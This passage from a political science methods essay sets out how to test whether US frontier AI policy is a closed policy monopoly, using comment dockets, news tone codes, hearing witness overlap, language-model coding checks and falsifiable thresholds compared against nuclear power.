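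Requests that went against the administration's known preferences would be a better test. If a company persuaded this White House to impose a new safety duty, for example, prior agreement would be a much less likely explanation than if it won faster permits. Anthropic asked for mandatory testing if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks. The plan supported work on evaluating models but, in IAPP's reading, contained no guardrails. This is one piece of evidence that not every leading developer could get what it asked for.

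Analysts also need to use the full docket. The government didn't publish the comments until late April, so early summaries relied on submissions that organisations chose to release or share. In the submissions it reviewed, Just Security found broad agreement on themes such as energy, export controls and overriding state laws. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* added nonprofits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wanted the government to keep developing voluntary standards. Neither summary could show that most people had written about copyright.

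### Numbers, evidence and influence

Research on other American rules, reviewed by Tran and colleagues, suggests that business often has more influence than its number of comments would imply. Early studies, including one by Marissa Golden in 1998, found little evidence that taking part gave business disproportionate influence. Later research by Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors, including Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), found that agencies responded to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on the final rules.

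Mass campaigns seem to have much less effect. According to the same review, a 2022 study by Steven Balla and colleagues found that they had little measurable influence on final rules. Both findings can be true if agencies pay attention to many separately argued comments but not to many copies of one. Former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency told researchers that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which organisations with expert staff can supply more easily.

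Agencies can cite a comment without following it. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, as Tran and colleagues summarise it, found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect their rules in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Counting how often a final document names companies would therefore overstate the companies' influence.

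These results may not carry over to the Action Plan. Agencies must consider comments on a proposed rule, and courts can review their decisions. The plan had no legal force, so the White House had less reason to answer critics or even acknowledge them. A docket on a binding AI rule would be a better comparison with the earlier research.

Tran and colleagues also tested for information capture, the concern that companies gain control by giving regulators more technical material than anyone else can match. In the 40 dockets, comments from governments, civil society groups, trade associations and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

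They conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. This is reasonable judging by citations, but a developer's most valuable information may have no source to cite. A developer can tell an agency what its unreleased model does, or how much a proposed test would cost, and few outsiders could check. The study also couldn't measure the effect on regulators, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation.

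Trade associations cited government documents at more than twice the rate of companies, and legal sources at more than three times the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write less formal comments and their associations make the legal case. If so, comparing companies alone with everyone else understates the evidence that business gives regulators.

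## Coding the tone of news coverage and of hearings

Witness lists and comment counts record who takes part in a debate, but a policy monopoly also depends on a favourable image. Baumgartner and Jones judged nuclear power's image by asking whether an industry leader would be pleased to see each magazine title. For AI, this question often has no clear answer. OpenAI's chief executive might be content with a headline that calls AI dangerous if the reporter also asks him what to do about the danger.

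### A procedure for news articles

The researcher first chooses a list of outlets and keeps it fixed for the whole period. If the researcher adds a critical magazine halfway through, the measured tone will become more negative even if no outlet has changed its coverage.

Keyword search results need heavy filtering. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news outlets for "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including false hits such as "Air India". They had a language model name each article's three central topics and kept the article only if AI was one of them. This left 8,924 articles, less than a fifth of the original set.

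The researcher draws a random sample of the filtered articles for each quarter. If 30 of 100 sampled articles are critical, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so a rise to 36 the next quarter could easily be chance. With 400 articles, the margin falls to about 4.5 points.

Titles are quick to code and allow a comparison with the nuclear series, but a title usually expresses only one judgement when the article may contain several. A sensible compromise is to code every title and the full text of perhaps one article in five, to see how often the tone of the title differs from that of the text.

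As with witness affiliations, two people should code part of the sample separately, but they will probably agree less often. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students judged whether each of 40 statements supported, opposed or was neutral towards a position. All four agreed on only 15, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.56. Single labels are therefore unreliable, so averages over many articles are safer.

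The last step is to plot the favourable, critical and neutral shares beside the number of articles. Some researchers instead subtract the critical share from the favourable share to get one "net tone" figure, but this can hide a growing dispute. A year with 30 per cent favourable, 20 per cent critical and 50 per cent neutral articles has a net tone of plus 10, and so does a year with 55 per cent favourable and 45 per cent critical.

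### Four codes instead of one

Suppose an article reports that an AI tool finds tumours earlier than doctors, that its developer hid the error rate, and that a health agency should test such tools before hospitals buy them. The article favours the technology, criticises the company and supports regulation. One coder could reasonably call it positive and another negative.

Hiray and colleagues labelled 1,000 sentences from House Energy and Commerce hearings to find out whether speakers favoured more or less use of fossil fuels. They counted opposition to biofuel as support for fossil fuels, so someone who opposed both would get the wrong label. A study of AI would make the same mistake if it treated criticism of a regulator as praise for developers.

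Separate codes avoid this. Coders answer four questions about each text, and "not raised" is always a possible answer.

| Code | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Does the text present AI as useful? | Asserted, disputed |
| Dangers | Does it present AI as harmful or risky? | Asserted, disputed |
| Developers' trustworthiness | Does it present the leading developers as competent and honest about their systems? | Trusted, distrusted |
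| Who should decide | Who does it suggest should set the limits? | Developers, officials who already work with them, outside bodies |

The danger code should also separate present harms from catastrophic ones. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study of AI news that proposed four narratives, including existential risk and immediate societal risks. A lawsuit over a chatbot and a warning about human extinction suggest very different remedies, probably applied by different people.

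Coders should also record who makes each judgement, because a journalist's own criticism of a company differs from a rival's criticism that the journalist quotes. Software can help. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) describes a system for Albanian news that scores the tone towards each named person separately from the tone of the whole article.

The table applies the codes to four headlines from articles on AI hearings. The second column uses the older question of whether an industry leader would be pleased.

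| Headline | Industry leader | Benefits | Dangers | Trust in developers | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S." (2025) | Pleased | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised | Developers |
| "Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat" (2026) | Pleased | Asserted | Disputed | Not raised | Not raised |
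| "Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident" (2026) | Unhappy | Not raised | Asserted | Borderline | Outside bodies |
| "AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing" (2026) | Probably unhappy | Not raised | Asserted | Not raised | Not raised |

The older question puts the last two headlines together as critical, but only the one about liability proposes that anyone outside the industry should control it. The New York headline doesn't even reveal whether the researchers were criticising the companies or speaking for them. (They were former AI researchers, and the companies' representatives testified separately.)

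The full text can also contain evidence that the title lacks. The article on Altman, for example, described the lawmakers he faced as largely friendly and deferential, which is evidence about trust.

Hearings need the same four codes, preferably for each witness and each questioner, because a single code for the whole hearing can hide disagreement. R Street's 2025 account of House Oversight Committee debates describes some lawmakers who wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and others who worried about privacy and security when the government uses it.

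### When developers warn of danger themselves

In the nuclear debate, talk of danger was a good indicator of which side someone was on. *Discourse Network Analysis of Nuclear Narratives* (Gupta, Ripberger and colleagues, 2022) describes two coalitions in the United States. Supporters emphasise cheap, reliable and carbon-free electricity, while opponents emphasise accidents, radiation and waste. The paper also cites research that closely links public support for nuclear power to trust in officials, agencies and the industry. If danger and distrust usually go together, coders can use a single code for both.

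Leading AI developers are an exception to this pattern. Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023) covers the May 2023 hearing at which Altman first testified. A lawmaker called AI's potential enormous and its danger profound. Altman assured the senators that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before release and had outside experts review them. He also pleaded under oath for Congress to regulate the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Threats and Promises Are Rare Unifying Issue in US Senate* (2023). An accurate article about the hearing would say a lot about AI's danger but could still leave readers thinking that OpenAI was the right company to manage it.

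A single code for tone could mislead. In an invented example, researchers code 200 articles in each of two years. Articles that describe AI as dangerous rise from 40 to 120 (20 to 60 per cent), but those that also express distrust of developers rise only from 20 to 24 (10 to 12 per cent). On a single scale, the image of AI would appear to have collapsed, much as that of nuclear power did around 1970. Separate codes would show that the share of danger articles that also express distrust of developers fell from half to a fifth.

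A chief executive's warning can weaken a policy monopoly, just as a critic's can, by giving other institutions a reason to step in. Altman's appeal for regulation invited outsiders to claim authority over his company, whatever his motives were. The code for who should decide is therefore the most important of the four, because it separates warnings used to argue for trusting the developers from warnings used to argue for an independent regulator.

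The codes also make the nuclear comparison testable. If AI follows the nuclear pattern, distrust of developers and support for outside control should rise along with talk of danger, before or while new committees take up the issue. If only talk of danger rises and the same few venues keep control, the more negative tone is weak evidence that the monopoly is breaking. If only talk of danger rises but new committees still take up the issue, that would suggest that fear of a technology can open an issue to new venues even while its developers stay respected.

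The nuclear baseline also has a weakness. Gupta et al. describe a mature dispute, after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had hardened opinions. Danger and distrust may have been less closely linked in the late 1960s, when magazine coverage began to turn negative. Recoding a few hundred nuclear titles from that period with the four codes would show whether they were, and would take fairly little work.

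### Coding what a hearing is for and how many sides it hears

In *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) coded 21,830 congressional hearings from 1971 to 2010 to study how well committees gather information, so they did not record whether a hearing favoured an industry. Their data cover more than a third of the hearings held in those years and exclude Senate hearings on nominations.

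The first code is a hearing's purpose. In a problem hearing, legislators examine whether an issue needs attention. In an implementation hearing, they examine whether an existing policy is working, and in a solution hearing, they weigh a proposal not yet adopted. The September 2025 Senate hearing on chatbots would be a problem hearing. The May 2025 House hearing on a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws would be a solution hearing.

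The second code is stance. A positional hearing presents only one side of a debate, and an exploratory hearing presents more than one side or gathers analysis without witnesses' personal opinions. The coders worked from published summaries and looked for particular phrases. "Objections to", "need for" and "importance of" suggest a positional hearing, while "analysis of", "status of" and "differing views on" suggest an exploratory one. A hearing is exploratory if even one witness disagrees with the others.

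| Issue | Witnesses per hearing | Solution hearings | Exploratory hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 11 | 44% | 69% |
| Science and technology | 8 | 31% | 71% |
| Banking and commerce | 9 | 30% | 55% |
| Defence | 9 | 47% | 81% |

Science and technology is the most natural baseline for AI, although many AI hearings are about commerce, where one-sided hearings were much more common. Among science and technology hearings, the exploratory share rose by about two percentage points with each Congress, while the share focused on solutions fell by about four. These trends are uncertain because the dataset has only 309 hearings on the subject across 20 Congresses, or about 15 per Congress, so a single hearing can shift a Congress's share by about seven points.

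A one-sided panel can do harm even without a policy monopoly. Lewallen and colleagues give the example of a bill against human trafficking that reached the Senate floor in 2015. The witnesses at the committee's hearing were four senators and four campaigners, not a closed circle protecting an industry. They all supported the bill, but none of them examined it in much detail. Democrats found a restriction on abortion funding in the bill only when the floor debate was about to start, and the dispute held up other Senate business.

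The opposite error, treating an exploratory hearing as an open one, is more serious for a test of monopoly. A hearing would count as exploratory if four engineers from the same developer explained how their model works and gave no opinions. A secure monopoly would hold many such hearings, since its members treat the remaining decisions as technical. Defence has the highest exploratory share of any issue in the data, yet few people would say Congress is especially open to critics of the armed forces. The code measures the kind of information a committee gathers, as its designers intended, so access needs a separate measure.

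The one-witness rule also depends on which question the coder is asking. The four executives at the May 2025 Senate hearing on winning the AI race agreed about streamlining policy but not about federal standards, so the hearing was positional on the first question and exploratory on the second. Coders building an AI dataset should therefore write down the question before coding a hearing, and record the split among witnesses as well as the label. The House panel on state AI laws split three to one, and that dissenting share of 25 per cent is more informative than the label "exploratory".

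### An industry group's analysis of the 2023 hearings

Chamber of Progress used an AI topic model to analyse what lawmakers discussed at 28 AI hearings in 2023. Ruth Whittaker, who wrote the study, said lawmakers began the year with deepfake audio clips and talk of a new federal agency, and ended it examining specific harms sector by sector. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour.

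These results concern topics, and the same topic can be raised in different tones. One lawmaker might mention China to argue against regulating American developers, and another to argue for controls on what those developers can export. Coding the same speeches for who the speaker thinks should decide would separate the two arguments.

Chamber of Progress describes itself as a centre-left technology industry coalition. It says that its corporate partners have no vote on its positions, but it still has a stake in the tone of hearings. In its *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*, chief executive Adam Kovacevich complained that lawmakers had an early sense of AI's risks but "less vision for the positive difference AI can make". A finding that Congress moved away from a new agency and towards narrower rules may be accurate, but many technology companies would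 welcome it. Independent coders should repeat the analysis on the transcripts before anyone relies on it.

### How critical AI news has been

Piper and Pearman offer the most useful recent figures on tone. They studied news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, dated January 2022 to September 2024, and used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify each story's moral and tone. To check whether any negativity was specific to AI, they added 4,000 articles that their filter had rejected as not mainly about AI.

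| Region | Negative, AI articles | Negative, comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

About two-thirds of North American articles on AI were neutral or positive. AI's image there was therefore mixed, but much less hostile than nuclear power's was by the late 1970s. North American articles that involved politics were the most negative, while those on health care, semiconductors and finance were generally more positive.

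North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. Adjusting for tone reduced this gap to 5.0 points. Piper and Pearman conclude that American and Canadian caution about AI mostly reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

The comparison behind this conclusion is flawed because both versions of the tone question ask how the story represents AI, and the models also had to answer it for articles that barely mention AI. It isn't clear what a negative answer means for a story about an airline or an election. The 40.8 per cent could reflect gloomy news in general, as Piper and Pearman assume, or the models' guesses about how those articles represent AI. Piper and Pearman also report a human check of the moral keywords but not of the tone labels.

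Their definition of caution is also broad. The cautionary keywords include "safety", "responsibility", "transparency" and "trust", so a story that praised a developer for responsible testing could count as cautionary even though it would strengthen the developer's image. The four codes are meant to prevent this confusion between danger and distrust.

Earlier coverage seems to have been friendlier, at least in some countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an analysis of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers from 2016 to 2021, 86 per cent of which framed AI positively. It also cites a 2019 study of 399 articles in the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*, which found most AI stories in the business and technology sections, with productivity and profit as the dominant frame. These figures can't be combined with Piper and Pearman's to show a decline,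 because the countries, newspapers and coding rules all differ. Measuring an American trend would require applying one coding rule to the same newspapers throughout.

### Whom reporters quote

A newspaper can be critical of AI and still rely on the industry to explain it. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. People working in the commercial technology industry made up 67 per cent of those quoted and 61 per cent of those mentioned. Only 3.5 per cent of those mentioned came from civil society organisations.

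Barakat also noticed that the newspaper tended to call industry sources "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". This pattern is close to what policy monopoly theory would predict. But she doesn't give the number of articles or quotations, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. Her sample also includes a story about a lawsuit between X and a group that researches online hate, which would probably fail a strict test of whether AI is the main subject, and stories about technology companies can be expected to quote people who work for them.

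Industry sources were prominent in Britain years earlier. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* covers eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets in 2018. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. The British figure counts articles and Barakat's counts people, so they don't show that reliance on industry has doubled.

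A new study should apply the witness codebook to everyone quoted, count both people and articles, and cross-tabulate the results with the four tone codes. If developers supply most of the quotations in articles that assert danger, the warnings come largely from insiders. If former employees, professors and families supply most of them, the coverage looks more like the wave of criticism of nuclear power.

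### Using a language model as a coder

A language model can read thousands of articles in the time two people take to read fifty. Recent evidence on its accuracy is encouraging. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took text classification tasks from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. Thirteen models and three doctoral students coded the texts with identical instructions. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and models and students tended to disagree on the same texts. Clearer instructions improved agreement for both.

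Each task had only two possible answers, which makes it simpler than coding a hearing for four separate judgements. The three students were also the researchers, though they coded without discussing difficult cases.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported much less reassuring results in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. Even the best models led to the wrong statistical conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses. The risk of a wrong conclusion was 5 per cent for spotting humour but, with some models, above 65 per cent for classifying ideology and frames, and tone coding is more like these tasks. By choosing among models and rewording the instructions a few times, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses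 where no real effect existed.

Newer models account for part of the difference between the two studies, but the studies also measured different things. A model can agree with human coders on most texts and still get a trend wrong if its errors become more common over time. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 articles criticise developers in both of two years. Articles in which developers themselves warn of danger rise from 10 to 40, and the model mislabels half of these as criticism. The measured share of criticism rises from 25 to 40 per cent, although the true share is still 20 per cent. The model's overall accuracy is 95 per cent in the first year and 80 per cent in the second, which many researchers would accept. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's errors across periods and speakers when they validate it.

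Nakamura and colleagues add that a model and a person sometimes disagree because the text is ambiguous, not because the model is wrong. If so, some of the wrong conclusions that Baumann and colleagues counted may reflect doubtful human labels. But Baumann's team found no correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of them.

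Vague instructions are another common source of error. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), a model labelled more science news as positive when its instructions didn't define the tone categories. Hiray and colleagues found that their trained classifiers were better at judging whether a sentence was relevant to energy than which side it took, so a classifier that identifies AI articles accurately may still code their tone poorly.

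The choice of texts for the human check also affects the result. Critical articles may be rare, so a random sample might contain very few. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of news about political pressure on the US central bank, therefore used the model's labels to pick 250 articles, with at least 75 from each category. The human raters saw neither the model's labels nor each other's.

Agreement between a model and human raters can look too high when texts are selected by the model's labels. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports kappas of 0.91 and 0.80 between a model and two human raters on 200 survey responses, some of which were selected this way. On the 100 responses chosen at random, those kappas fell to 0.71 and 0.66, while the kappa between the two raters was 0.80. The model also agreed more closely with the rater who had adapted its instructions, so at least one rater should have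 had no part in writing them.

Researchers can correct for selection by weighting the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model labels 100 of 1,000 articles as distrustful of developers. People read 50 of these and confirm 40, then read 50 of the other 900 and find five that the model missed. They agree with the model on 85 of the 100 articles they read. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives 80 confirmed articles and 90 missed ones, so the true total is about 170, and the model found fewer than half of them. The estimate of missed articles rests on only five cases, so researchers should read more articles from that group.

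A practical plan for a study of AI's image is to fix the instructions and model version in advance, run at least two models, and have people read the articles on which the models disagree. Human coders should also label a separate random sample from each year, which provides a small series based only on human labels. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels used alone produced false positives only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. A sample that small will miss many real changes, but it is a good check on an apparently dramatic one.

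## Combining the measures into a test of monopoly

A fair test of monopoly needs rival hypotheses, with their predictions written down before anyone codes the data. Suppose a study finds that many committees hold hearings on frontier AI, companies fill half the witness seats, news coverage is becoming more negative and Congress has passed almost no binding law. Someone who believes in a monopoly could argue that the companies blocked the laws, while someone who doubts it could argue that so many active committees prove the issue is open. Neither would have to change their mind, because neither made a prediction beforehand.

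### Three rival hypotheses

If frontier AI is a closed monopoly, a small and stable group of developers, specialists and officials wins nearly every dispute, even when critics take part. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, give one reason to expect this. They argue that the launch of ChatGPT and the spread of generative AI sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies.

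In an open contest, established opponents meet regularly, each side can reach an institution with real authority, and each sometimes wins. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists many groups with a reason to take part, because AI seems likely to threaten the economic interests of education, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies. But the hypothesis of an open contest holds only if the record shows that these groups actually take part.

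Frontier AI may also be too new to have a settled subsystem. In that case, participants come and go, positions are still forming, and nobody has established control. Leach quotes Langdon Winner's argument that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix it in place. A monopoly could therefore still form, and a study that ended too early would miss it.

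Unlike these hypotheses, regulatory capture involves a judgment about whether policy is good. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Diagnosing capture therefore requires some agreement on the public interest, but the paper's 17 interviews with AI policy experts produced 14 different goals for regulation. Monopoly and capture can also occur separately, since a closed group could govern well and an industry could capture a single rule in an otherwise open field.

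| Evidence | Closed monopoly | Open contest | Unsettled issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | Few can bind developers, and the rest defer to them | Several can bind developers, and some are hostile | Many hold hearings, few act, and the leader keeps changing |
| Witnesses | The same core appears in most venues | Two or more camps appear in most venues | Few organisations return |
| Positions within the core | Mostly agree on who should decide | Divided | Unclear or shifting |
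| Tone | Trust in developers stays high, even if talk of danger rises | Trust is in steady dispute | Trust swings with events |
| Policy outcomes | The core wins nearly every dispute | Each side wins some | Few disputes reach a decision |
| After a major accident | The same venues keep control | Critics win a new rule or venue | New venues and participants arrive |

Counting the organisations that return is the best way to tell an unsettled issue from a monopoly or a contest. Suppose 100 organisations testify in one Congress and 30 of them return in the next. If 25 of the 30 want developers and their existing official partners to set the limits, the result fits a monopoly, while a split of 15 to 15 fits a contest. If only eight return, the issue is probably unsettled, whatever those eight want.

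Coders should judge outcomes by who asked for them, rather than count every strict rule as a defeat for the industry. A licensing law, for example, could be a victory for the largest developers if they had requested it. R Street argues that worries about AI safety give established firms a moral justification for seeking rules that benefit them. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees instead feared that industry would secure weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also holds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors.

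Adding the rows into a single score would hide which ones matched the monopoly column. An issue that matched on venues, witnesses and tone would score three out of six, the same as one that matched on positions, outcomes and the aftermath of an accident, but the second would be much better evidence of control.

### Different venues, same witnesses

The effective number of venues, calculated from each committee's share of hearings, does not measure which organisations testified. In an invented example, each of five committees holds four hearings and hears from ten organisations. The effective number of venues is five whether the committees all hear from the same ten organisations or from 50 different ones. In the first case, critics who reach a new committee meet the same industry representatives there.

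The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two witness lists. It is the number of organisations on both lists divided by the number of different organisations on at least one. If two committees each hear ten organisations and share four, there are 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 different organisations, and the overlap is 4 out of 16, or 25 per cent.

Whether an overlap of 25 per cent is high depends on how many organisations work on the issue. If each committee picked ten at random from a pool of 50, they would share two on average, an overlap of about 11 per cent. With a pool of 25, they would share four on average, so chance alone would produce an overlap of 25 per cent.

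The measure can also understate the overlap between lists of unequal length, as real hearings show. The six "Oversight of AI" hearings drew on 20 organisations, counting the first current employer that Leach lists for each witness and leaving out William Saunders, who had none. Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce hearing in May 2025 drew on four. OpenAI and Microsoft were on both lists, so the overlap is 2 out of 22, or 9 per cent. Even if all four had been on the earlier list, it would have been only 20 per cent. Dividing by the length of the shorter list instead gives 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent. Researchers should publish both figures.

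There is more repetition between venues than within one. No witness and, under this rule, no organisation appeared at more than one of the six "Oversight of AI" hearings. But at least seven of the 20 organisations (35 per cent) also took part in Chuck Schumer's closed forums: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mila (through Yoshua Bengio) and Berkeley (through Stuart Russell). This group includes developers and two of the scientists who wanted them to pause, so it doesn't look much like a closed circle of allies.

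The May 2025 House hearing on state AI laws shared no organisation with either Senate list. But one of its witnesses represented the US Chamber of Commerce, and if any company on the Senate lists belonged to the Chamber, the panels overlapped more than this count shows. A second version of the calculation should count a company as present when its trade association testifies.

Witnesses can also repeat each other by relying on the same research. Tran and colleagues summarise a study by Furnas and colleagues, which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cited largely different scientific papers. Only 5 per cent of the papers were cited by both sides. A similar count for AI could show whether apparently independent witnesses depend on studies that developers produced or paid for.

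### From pairs of committees to a network

With more than a few venues, a table with a row for each organisation and a column for each venue is easier to work with than a list of pairs. A 1 marks an appearance. The four venues in this invented table all hold the same number of hearings.

| Organisation | Committee A | Committee B | Committee C | Agency | Venues reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
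| Developer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Developer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Trade association | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| University | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Union | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Campaign group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State official | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of venues is four, and every venue hears at least one witness from outside the industry. But three organisations hold 10 of the 14 places (71 per cent), and each of the four outsiders appears only once. The average overlap across the six pairs of venues is 40 per cent.

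Now suppose the campaign group and the trade association swap places, so that the campaign group appears in three venues and the trade association in only one. The core's share and the average overlap don't change, even though a critic of the developers now appears almost everywhere. The table therefore needs another column that records each organisation's position on who should set the limits, coded from its testimony. The results fit a monopoly if the core organisations agree on this, and a contest if they are divided.

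Many network programs turn a table like this into a map with a line between any two organisations that appeared together. This gives large meetings far too much weight. A hearing with four witnesses produces six lines, while a forum with 22 guests produces 231, about as many as 38 such hearings. Keeping the original table, with organisations on one side and venues on the other, avoids the problem.

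Researchers can test whether particular venues share more organisations than expected by using software to reshuffle the table thousands of times, keeping every row and column total the same. If Committees B and C share more organisations in the real table than in 95 per cent of the reshuffled ones, they probably draw on a common circle. This test can't show whether the core is unusually dominant, because every reshuffled table keeps the number of venues each organisation reached. Judging dominance requires a comparison with other issues.

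### A study that two teams could carry out

The study could cover three full Congresses, from January 2021 to January 2027. The main sample would be every congressional hearing, federal docket and state legislative hearing whose main subject is frontier models, and the study would report the wider set of AI hearings alongside it. Stanford HAI's counts for 2022, 2023 and 2025 add up to 251 witnesses at AI hearings in Congress, so the full congressional list should include several hundred. At ten minutes each, coding 500 witnesses would take each of two coders about 83 hours.

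Two other people should code the policy outcomes without seeing the witness data. Otherwise a coder who knew that OpenAI had testified five times might see its influence in an ambiguous clause.

Social media and biotechnology would make useful comparisons with AI if researchers match the issues by age instead of calendar year. Year one could be the first year Congress held at least five hearings mainly about the subject. Both comparisons have flaws. Some of the same companies are prominent in both social media and AI, so a similar result for the two might reflect the power of large technology firms in general. Biotechnology involved different firms, but Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995 and depended less on outsiders for technical advice.

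Older work on data privacy suggests what a stable image looks like in testimony. Ari Waldman, whose research Leach cites, examined more than 15 hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee from 2015 to 2020. He found that information industry executives at every hearing promoted the idea that privacy means individuals controlling what they disclose. A similar count for AI could track whether developers' preferred answer to who should decide stays the same across hearings, and how often senators repeat it.

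The study should also include nuclear power as a check on the method. The thresholds should classify nuclear power as a monopoly in the late 1950s but not in the late 1970s. If they don't, they need to change before anyone applies them to AI.

The table below lists results that would count against a monopoly. The cut-offs are starting points that researchers should adjust using the nuclear data and then keep fixed.

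| What a monopoly requires | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A few organisations appear in most venues | The core's share of places is no higher than for social media and biotechnology at the same age |
| The core agrees on who should decide | At least a third of the core's testimony favours outside bodies |
| A favourable image protects the core | At least half of the articles that assert danger also express distrust of developers, two years in a row |
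| The core controls decisions | Opponents win at least a third of disputes over binding rules |
| Control lasts | Fewer than half of the core's organisations return in the next Congress |

If the core group lost a third of the disputes over binding rules, that alone would refute the claim of monopoly, because control is part of the definition. If the policy image were unfavourable, a small group could still have control, but without the favourable image that usually protects it. A low share of witness places for the core group would be weaker evidence against monopoly, since the people in control may not need to testify.

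The result on disputes will be imprecise for some years. If there are only 12 disputes over binding rules and the core wins nine, its success rate is 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 95 per cent. That range includes both an even contest and almost complete control. Including minor decisions would narrow the interval, but it would count a dispute over a disclosure form the same as one over a licensing law.

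Researchers should then repeat the analysis with the borderline hearings removed, with heavily funded think tanks counted as industry, and with each committee chair left out in turn. The last check would show how much any evidence for an open contest depends on one senator, such as Josh Hawley.

Researchers can no longer make fully blind predictions about 2021 to 2026, because the best-known events of those years are already public, but they can still register predictions before coding the rest of the record. A stricter test would apply the same rules to the Congress that begins in January 2027.

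### Staged hearings and access without influence

A critic could reply that hearings are staged, so these measures don't show who influences policy. Chairs choose most of the witnesses and often know what they want them to say. The House held its hearing on the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws a week after the full committee had approved the ban, so the witnesses can't have influenced that vote.

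Even a staged hearing is evidence of whom a chair considers worth showing to the public. Hughes distinguishes floor speeches, which take members of Congress very little effort, from subcommittee hearings and bills, which take far more and signal that policy might change. A chair who puts that effort into a hearing with four chief executives reveals something about the industry's standing, even if nobody in the room learns anything. The dataset should record whether each hearing came before the first draft of a policy, between the draft and the vote, or after the vote, because only hearings held before the vote can help to show that witnesses persuaded anyone.

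Access is different from influence. Most witnesses at that House hearing favoured restricting state regulation, but six weeks later the Senate removed the ban, so a researcher who looked only at the witness list would have misjudged which side won.

Agenda data don't show what policy results from a hearing. *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project* (Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin, 2015) reviews the project's measures, methods, findings and explanations. One hearing could lead to a strict law and another with the same topic code to nothing at all. A jump in the number of AI hearings is therefore good evidence of attention but very weak evidence about who is winning.

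A match between a policy and one group's requests doesn't establish that the group influenced the policy. Tran and colleagues cite Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match a group's preferences even if the group hasn't captured the regulator. They add that computational studies of large sets of comments have found, at best, weak associations between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. A convincing case for influence needs a dated request, contact with someone who could grant it, a later change in the text and a reason to doubt that the change would have happened anyway.

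### Issues that never reach a hearing

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a "second face" of power. They argued that powerful groups, as well as winning open disputes, can confine politics to questions that don't threaten them, so that other complaints never come up for decision. This is a problem for any study that counts hearings, because the most secure monopoly would keep threatening issues from getting a hearing at all.

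The monopoly claim becomes impossible to refute if hostile hearings are taken as proof that companies hold a powerful position that is under attack, and the absence of hearings is taken as proof that they have suppressed debate. The number of AI hearings since 2023 rules out the simplest version of the claim, in which developers keep the whole subject off the agenda. Developers could still keep particular proposals off the agenda, such as a pause in development or a licence for each large model.

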